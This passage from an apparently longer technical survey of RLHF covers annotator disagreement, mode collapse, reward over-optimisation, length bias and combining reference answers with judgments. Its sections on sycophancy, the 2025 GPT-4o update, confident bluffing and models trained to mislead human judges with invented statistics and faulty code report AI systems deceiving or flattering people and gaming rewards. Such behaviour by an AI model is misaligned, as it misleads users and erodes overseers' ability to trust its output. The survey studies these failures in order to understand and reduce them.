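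A developer could also avoid disagreement by training only on pairs that judges agree about. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using pairs of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected and several annotators had judged. For one pair, all 22 annotators chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. For another, the two summaries of a post about a road trip received 11 votes each.

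The researchers made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest agreement, a balanced range, and a random selection. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

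They also measured how well the reward models' scores matched expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the scores and ratings give the same order.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
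| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model learned more about factual consistency from high-agreement pairs, and more about coherence and relevance from pairs with a balanced range of agreement. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that annotators agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs learns superficial differences. Discarding disputed pairs would therefore have removed evidence of minority views and changed which qualities the model learned to reward.

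When the team used the reward models to train a small summariser, the balanced range again did best and the lowest agreement did worst. They measured this only with ROUGE, which had predicted people's choices poorly in the original project. The random selection also resembled the balanced range, so small differences between those two mean little.

Most disagreement about summaries may not reflect lasting differences in what people want. Gooding and Mansoor note that the researchers on the original project agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. Some may have given way to colleagues, but many had probably missed something. Discussion would do less to resolve disagreements that come from different needs or tastes, such as whether a route should avoid steps.

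### Variety in one model's answers

Even when people agree that many answers are good, as with jokes or story ideas, a model can lose most of them in training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites later work in which people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced less varied content.

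Newer measurements show that the loss of variety depends on which kind of variety researchers measure. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO. Variety of wording rose from 0.41 to 0.50, while variety of meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The average number of functionally distinct answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

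The loss of minority views and less common answers could begin with the labels. In the 2025 paper that introduced "verbalized sampling", Zhang and colleagues argued that annotators favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports their finding that annotators tended to prefer answers to which language models assigned a higher probability before any fine-tuning, even when the answers were equally correct.

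A slight preference of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose judges add $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$ to an answer's true quality $q(y)$. Putting this score into the formula for the optimal policy gives:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model tells one of two equally good jokes ten times as often as the other, then with $\alpha = 0.1$, judges choose the familiar joke only 56% of the time. But after training with $\beta = 0.1$, the model tells the familiar joke 100 times as often as the other, and with $\beta = 0.01$, $10^{11}$ times as often. More labels would not help, because the reward model would accurately reproduce the judges' preference.

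Verbalized sampling is meant to recover the lost variety without retraining. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), and then draws one according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the possible answers with verbalized sampling and 92.8% with the plain request. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89.3% and 92.4%. These results are evidence against the verbalized sampling prompt, but they don't test whether annotators favour familiar text.

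### Whether the direction of the KL divergence explains the loss

A common explanation is that SFT covers every good answer because it minimises the forward KL, the divergence from the writers' distribution of answers to the model's. On this account, RLHF concentrates on one good answer because it minimises the reverse KL, the divergence from the model's distribution to its target.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the direction of the KL matters only when the model can't match its target. Otherwise both directions lead to the same policy, and how varied its answers are depends on the target. In the museum example with $\beta = 0.1$, the target gives A 98% of the time. Training a model with SFT on answers sampled from that target would minimise the forward KL, and the model would still give A 98% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, reverse KL keeps the 60/40 split.

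Changing the direction of the penalty itself has a different effect, because it changes the target. If the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the optimal policy is:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_0(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

The constant $\Lambda$ is larger than every score, and its value makes the probabilities add up to one. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives A in the museum example when all answers start equally likely.

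| $\beta$ | Usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ | Swapped penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99% |

Using a different penalty slows the loss of B but doesn't prevent it. This may partly reconcile the findings of GX-Chen and colleagues with those of Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who studied models trained on problems with checkable answers. Such models often get better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it in several. Li and colleagues partly blame the usual penalty and propose other divergences. A different divergence can preserve more variety at the same $\beta$, though none guarantees that variety will be preserved.

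Common settings make the target distribution very narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used, a score difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two answers more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, if both were equally likely before training. If two answers have equal scores, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged at any $\beta$, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one.

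But their simplest experiment shows that the target can't be the whole explanation. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model equally for giving the number 1 or 2 in the right format. In all but one of the runs with ordinary training, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model favoured. Since the rewards were equal, the optimum should have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s.

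Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. For an idealised policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each answer, maximising the expected reward changes the ratio between answers $i$ and $j$ at this rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{\pi(i)}{\pi(j)} = \pi(i)\, a(i) - \pi(j)\, a(j)$$

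Here $a$, the advantage, is an answer's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Suppose a model gives the answer 1 with probability 0.5, the answer 2 with probability 0.3, and an invalid answer otherwise. Both numbers earn a reward of 1 and invalid answers earn 0, so the average is 0.8 and each number has an advantage of 0.2. The right side is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, so 1's lead over 2 grows only because the model already gives 1 more often.

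The collapse is not inevitable, although Sinha and colleagues say it is. The drift slows as invalid answers disappear, and it would stop if every answer earned the same reward. A KL penalty also pushes the ratio back towards its starting value, though only weakly when $\beta$ is small. Tajwar and colleagues likewise attribute fast concentration on a few answers to how the model changes before training reaches its optimum.

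The direction of the KL divergence matters when the model can't match the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small $\beta$ can then favour a narrow policy. For example, suppose the best varied policy within reach gives valid answers 99% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model, while a narrow policy gives valid answers 99.9% of the time, at a divergence of 5. With $\beta = 0.01$, the varied policy has the higher objective, 0.980 against 0.949. With $\beta = 0.001$, the narrow policy has the higher objective, 0.994 against 0.989, although it is only slightly more reliable.

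SFT also doesn't reliably preserve variety, contrary to the other half of the common explanation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that models can be less or more varied than their target after SFT, depending on the model and dataset.

### Changing the reward to keep more answers

If the target is too narrow, developers can choose a wider one. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good answer and take the good answer $z$ that the starting model is most likely to give. They then replace the score of every good answer $y$ with:

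$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

In the formula for the optimal policy, $\pi_0(y)$ now cancels, so all good answers become equally likely. In the experiment with numbers, many runs learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often. On the chat prompts, the number of distinct answers was 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with the swapped one, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. Scores from a separate reward model also rose, although variety of meaning stayed below the original model's. In the museum example, whoever sets the threshold decides what happens to the minority. A threshold that admits both routes would produce a 50/50 split. One that admits only A would leave both scores as they were, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy would still give B only 2% of the time.

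Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by how often it appears among the current samples, which makes the ideal policy give answers in proportion to their rewards. In a simulated grid with several equally good destinations, ordinary training settled on one, while their method found them all. Scores learned from comparisons don't suit this method, because their zero point is arbitrary. If the two routes score 0.41 and 0, the policy always gives A. Adding 1 to both scores fits the comparisons equally well, but the policy then gives A only 58% of the time.

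## How errors of judgment become behaviour

Annotators also make mistakes, and a mistake in a comparison affects training differently from a mistake in a reference answer. Suppose 5% of the reference summaries of the museum's announcement give the reopening date as 21 June instead of 12 June. A model that imitates the full set of summaries perfectly gives the wrong date 5% of the time. Training on reference answers therefore reproduces an error about as often as annotators make it.

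Random mistakes in comparisons do limited harm. If judges who prefer C to A 88% of the time record the wrong choice once in ten comparisons, C still wins 80% of them, though its lead in score shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. A consistent mistake is worse because it raises the score of every answer of a certain kind, and training then leads the model to produce more of them.

### A small bonus for length

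Suppose that the starting model's summaries follow a normal distribution with an average length of 40 words and a standard deviation of 10. They are all equally good, but judges slightly favour longer ones, and each extra word adds 0.01 points to the score. A summary that is 10 words longer than its rival then wins 52.5% of comparisons, a bias that few people would notice. Putting this score into the formula for the optimal policy, with $\ell$ for the number of words, gives:

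$$\pi^*(\ell) \propto e^{-(\ell - 40)^2/200}\; e^{0.01\,\ell/\beta}$$

This is another normal distribution with the same spread, but its average is $40 + 1/\beta$ words.

| Policy | Average length in words | Summaries longer than 60 words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 2% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 41 | 3% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 50 | 16% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 60 | 50% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 90 | 99.9% |
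| $\beta = 0.01$ | 140 | over 99.99% |

An imitator would still write 40 words on average. With $\beta = 0.01$, the trained policy writes summaries that are typically ten standard deviations longer than the starting model's. Judges would never have compared summaries that long, so their labels can't show whether they would still like them.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Over-optimisation means raising a learned score past the point where people still find the answers better. Stiennon and colleagues measured it by training policies against an early version of their reward model with different KL penalties, then asking labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the summaries fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually policies with higher scores wrote summaries that people liked less.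 One of these policies reached a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 for the project's final large policy.

Measuring the whole curve with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

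The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model and on the method, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

For best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the peak in the formula is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

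Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but passing through the same data four times did not. A KL penalty had no more effect than stopping training early, since the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved and not on the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

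Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold score fell. If a learned score were the true score plus such noise, and the true score were also normally distributed, choosing answers with higher learned scores would still raise the true score, but by less than the learned score. If the true score and the noise had equal variances, the true score would rise half as much. The reward models' errors must therefore have had some other pattern.

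DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula also described how win rates changed under DPO and similar methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that researchers still lack an equally clear formula for the number of comparisons.

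One response is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, which improved the summaries in the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues. New comparisons can correct a reward model's errors about what people prefer, but they can't correct errors in people's own judgment. Ziegler's labelers rewarded copied sentences, so more comparisons from them would have reinforced the copying. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's scores were correct by definition, so their curves don't include the effect of human judges' errors.

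### Length

Reward models can exaggerate a preference for length. When labelers edited summaries to improve them, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

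The effect on trained policies can be large. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement learning in three settings had raised the reward mostly by making answers longer. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. They tried a range of remedies and traced the problem mainly to reward models, which easily pick up length biases in the comparisons. If evaluators also favour long answers, though, this experiment can't show whether length made the answers better or only look better.

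Length still predicts the scores of more recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested models trained to have no length bias. For one 8-billion-parameter model from the research institute AllenAI, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.37 on RewardBench 2, a public test. A further correction, developed on a different kind of data, raised the correlation to 0.44. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that adding a length correction to DPO did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Adjusting for length in the evaluation is easier, and in the Reddit experiment it lowered the feedback model's win rate by about 5 points.

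These corrections could also remove something that people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) itself proposes a correction, but acknowledges that people often prefer thorough explanations with evidence to short, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. The right correlation between length and score may therefore not be zero. Likewise, a friendly tone or a clear list can make an answer more useful, so a developer who treats all style as bias would be overriding the preferences of the people the model is meant to serve.

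This defence justifies only some extra length. A reader who slightly prefers 50 words to 40 may not want 140, but a reward model that has learned only "longer is better" will keep giving longer answers higher scores. The defence also doesn't cover preferences that judges would give up if they knew more. A judge who wanted a detailed summary would still want one after checking the facts, but a judge who believed a false date because it came with plenty of detail would no longer prefer that answer after learning the date was wrong.

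### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, the researchers replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4, which had correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, apologised and named India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

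To test whether comparisons reward this behaviour, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer people chose, although they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But if people prefer one answer to another 56% of the time, training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other answer's by 11.

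That calculation assumes that the two answers are otherwise equally good, which is often false. If $s$ is the share of answers that wrongly agree with the user, the formula for the optimal policy implies:

$$\frac{ds}{d(1/\beta)} = s(1 - s)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score of the answers of each kind that the policy currently writes. Stronger optimisation increases sycophancy only if the agreeing answers score higher on average. A reward model can give a bonus for agreement and still reduce sycophancy if the agreeing answers lose more than that bonus for being false or vague.

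This may explain why Sharma's team got mixed results when they optimised against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but during reinforcement learning the model became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed too.

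A newer study also suggests that comparisons are not the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from before fine-tuning, after SFT, after preference training and at release. Models without fine-tuning rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every fine-tuned version sometimes did. When the objection named another answer, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The fine-tuned versions included SFT models, so training on reference answers may also teach a model to give way.

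### How much a better judge would help

Sharma's team also tested how well judges resist a convincing falsehood. They collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, produced a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with it and a truthful one that explained the mistake. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. The workers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why, the reward model preferred the sycophantic one for 95% of all the misconceptions.

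The team then drew 4,096 answers for each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and kept the highest-scoring one. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones would have done so only about 25% of the time, presumably because the model sometimes produced no truthful answer. A better judge could therefore have prevented about two thirds of these failures. A much easier remedy, adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored, helped, but far less than the ideal judge.

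*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches its exact optimum. In that setting, sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves and not from a failure to learn them, so more labels from the same judges would not help. The paper derives a correction to the reward but has not tested it in training. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because asking which of two answers is better inevitably loses information. This goes too far, since the ideal judge was also only choosing between answers.

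In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that, although they found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, they found no research on whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. An assistant that reconsiders after an objection may seem polite to one user and spineless to another. This difference in perception matters less when the assistant replaces a correct answer with a false one.

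### The GPT-4o update

Unlike Sharma's crowd workers, chatbot users who rate answers often hold the misconception in question, so they may be more likely to reward agreement. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

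OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a ChatGPT update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

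OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to decide whether the training had worked. Afterwards it decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. OpenAI said in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

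### A confident tone

Judges can also miss errors because an answer sounds confident. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to write confidently or cautiously, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 1,500 texts, another marked errors and a third rated how assertive the texts were. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

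Crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in confident texts. They also thought texts written under instructions to be cautious contained more factual errors than texts written without such instructions, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that this doesn't show which causes the other, because better answers may also sound more confident. Complex language was a more useful sign of accuracy, since the researchers found fewer factual errors in complex texts.

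Even careful raters had trouble separating accuracy from their general impression. As a check, the team sometimes showed people a text that answered a different prompt. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but no less true, yet people marked more factual errors in it. In a regression of overall ratings on error types, refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

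A made-up calculation shows how this could teach a model to bluff. Suppose that the model has a 20% chance of guessing a fact correctly. A judge gives 1 point to an answer that seems right, −1 to one with an error that the judge notices, and 0 to an admission of ignorance. If the judge notices a fraction $q$ of errors, a confident guess earns an average of:

$$1 - 2 \times 0.8\,q = 1 - 1.6\,q$$

Guessing pays unless the judge notices more than 62.5% of errors. Like confident references, comparisons can therefore teach a model to guess.

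Hosking's team offer only preliminary evidence that this happens in training. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which had learned from preference scores without on-policy reinforcement learning. But the two models differed in many other ways. The comparison does show that an answer can earn a high rating without sounding as assertive.

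The team suggests using trained judges with an incentive to be careful, or combining several people's judgments. Stiennon et al. trained their labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. This agreement shows that the labellers had learned the intended standard, but it would not reveal a bias towards confident writing if the researchers shared that bias.

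### Answers that persuade without being right

A policy might go further and learn to make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers used one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on judgments of similar arguments. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

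The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results, allowing three minutes per question and ten per program. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The last column covers only tasks that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgments, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
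|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained model invented statistics and quotations more convincingly and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, so they had not become careless.

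But these numbers probably overstate what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages the questions were about. The code also cut the passages given to the model in training so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The model could seldom work out the right answer, and its reward could not depend on whether it did, so it could improve its reward mainly by sounding plausible. Wen, the original paper's first author, replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either, but those judges had other help.

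Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the Chatbot Arena reward, using the newer Llama 3.1, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the information again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific reward. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain the model with complete ones.

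The original results are therefore better evidence about training when nobody checks the facts than about RLHF in general. Chandna's team accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Wen's team had also trained models with a reward for being correct instead of one that imitated human judges. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

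## Using reference answers and judgments together

Wen's team could reward correctness because they had the right answers to check against. Developers have combined reference answers with judgments in several ways, since a reference can supply a fact that the judge lacks and the judge can notice when a reference is poor.

| Combination | What training raises | What the reference decides |
|---|---|---|
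| Reference against the model's own answer | The reference's lead over that answer | The whole text |
| Similarity reward | Word overlap with the reference, or the reference's probability | Wording and length |
| Checked final answer | The share of attempts that end in the right result | The result only |
| Corrected draft | The corrected version's probability and its lead over the draft | The edited words |
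| Judge with a reference or checklist | The judge's score | What the judge looks for |

### The reference against the model's own answer

SPIN starts from a model that has already gone through SFT and has it answer the training prompts again. It then treats each reference as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use the DPO loss, with the model from the previous round, $\pi_t$, as the starting model and $\lambda$ in the role of $\beta$:

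$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^* \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^* \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference and $y'$ is the model's answer. After each round, the newly trained model writes the next set of rejected answers.

Nobody judges these pairs. In the example with three summaries, people write A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the model writes all three equally often. In pairs of A and C, A is the reference six times out of seven, because people write it six times as often. The loss treats this as evidence that A is better, although judges pick C over A 88% of the time.

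The score that best fits such pairs is $\log(p(y)/\pi_t(y))$, the same reward that a discriminator supplies in inverse reinforcement learning. Putting it into the formula for the optimal policy gives:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y) \left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 2$, one round moves the probabilities of A, B and C from a third each to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. With $\lambda = 1$, one round is enough to reach the writers' proportions. Chen and colleagues prove that training settles at those proportions, which are also the target of SFT.

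Swamy and colleagues show that a linear version of SPIN matches SFT at every step, and not only at the end. This version drops the logistic function and draws fresh samples from the current policy for each update:

$$L_{\text{linear}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y^*}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^*)}{\pi_0(y^*)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_0(y')}\right]$$

The starting model is fixed, so it adds nothing to the gradient. The first term then has the same gradient as SFT. The second term lowers the log-probability of the model's own samples, and its average gradient is:

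$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y')] = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y')}{\pi(y')} = \nabla \sum_{y'} \pi(y') = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of a model's possible answers always add up to one, so pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model writes it changes nothing on average. Arranging references and samples as comparisons therefore adds no information about quality, and the text of the references is still the only outside information.

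Chen's team did not use the linear version. Because their rejected answers stay fixed during a round, a linear loss could fall without limit as the probabilities of those answers approached zero. With the logistic loss, only the first update of each round is, on average, proportional to the SFT update. Later updates give more weight to pairs in which the reference answer's probability has risen less, relative to the rejected answer's, since the round began.

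SPIN can still help when SFT has stopped short of its target. Chen's team started from a Mistral-7B model trained with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. Over four rounds of SPIN, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further passes of SFT added no more than about 1%. After two rounds, the SPIN model also beat a model trained from the same checkpoint with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. In one example, the original model invented precise percentages when asked how people in Southampton commute, while the reference answer included a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round of SPIN, the model gave a description without percentages.

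Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of references limits how good a model trained with SPIN can become. OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues used as references, although the paper describes them as human data, so the limit was the quality of those models' answers. SPIN also trains a model away from its own answer when that answer is better than the reference. Xu and colleagues avoided this in translation by treating the reference as one of three candidates and using scoring models to select the preferred one.

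### Word overlap as the reward

Reinforcement learning can also reward answers for resembling a reference. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with BLEU, the overlap measure from the translation experiments. BLEU also penalises answers shorter than the reference, so an answer half as long keeps 37% of its score.

The summarisation experiments are weak evidence against combining reference answers with judgments, because their references were poor. Chang's team had language models write references for 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, then checked how often BLEU gave a higher score to the answer that a user had preferred.

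| Method of choosing between two answers | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 60.9% |
| Pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, references from five models | 74.2% |
| Two reward models trained on preferences | about 75% to 78% |

The team then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks. Humans wrote about half of the references in the pool they drew from. The table gives the average score on four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

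| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Using BLEU as the reward produced about 90% of the learned reward's gain for the larger Qwen model and about 60% for the smaller one. For Llama, which had already gone through SFT on 50,000 prompts, more SFT worked better than either reward. Random rewards barely improved the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gains.

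Human judgments were less conclusive. Two co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which reward had produced them. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, and the second annotator preferred the other answer in the remaining 47.5% of pairs.

Like SFT, an overlap reward can penalise a harmless synonym as much as a false date. It also agreed poorly with people's judgments on maths, where "0.5" and "one half" are equally right but share no words. And it can fail to discourage habits that are absent from the references. The larger Qwen model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appeared in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suggest that training amplified a tendency already present in the model.

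### The probability of the reference as the reward

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Datasets usually contain only the answer, so SFT can't teach the reasoning directly. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, reward a piece of reasoning $z$ for making the reference more likely:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

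Its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

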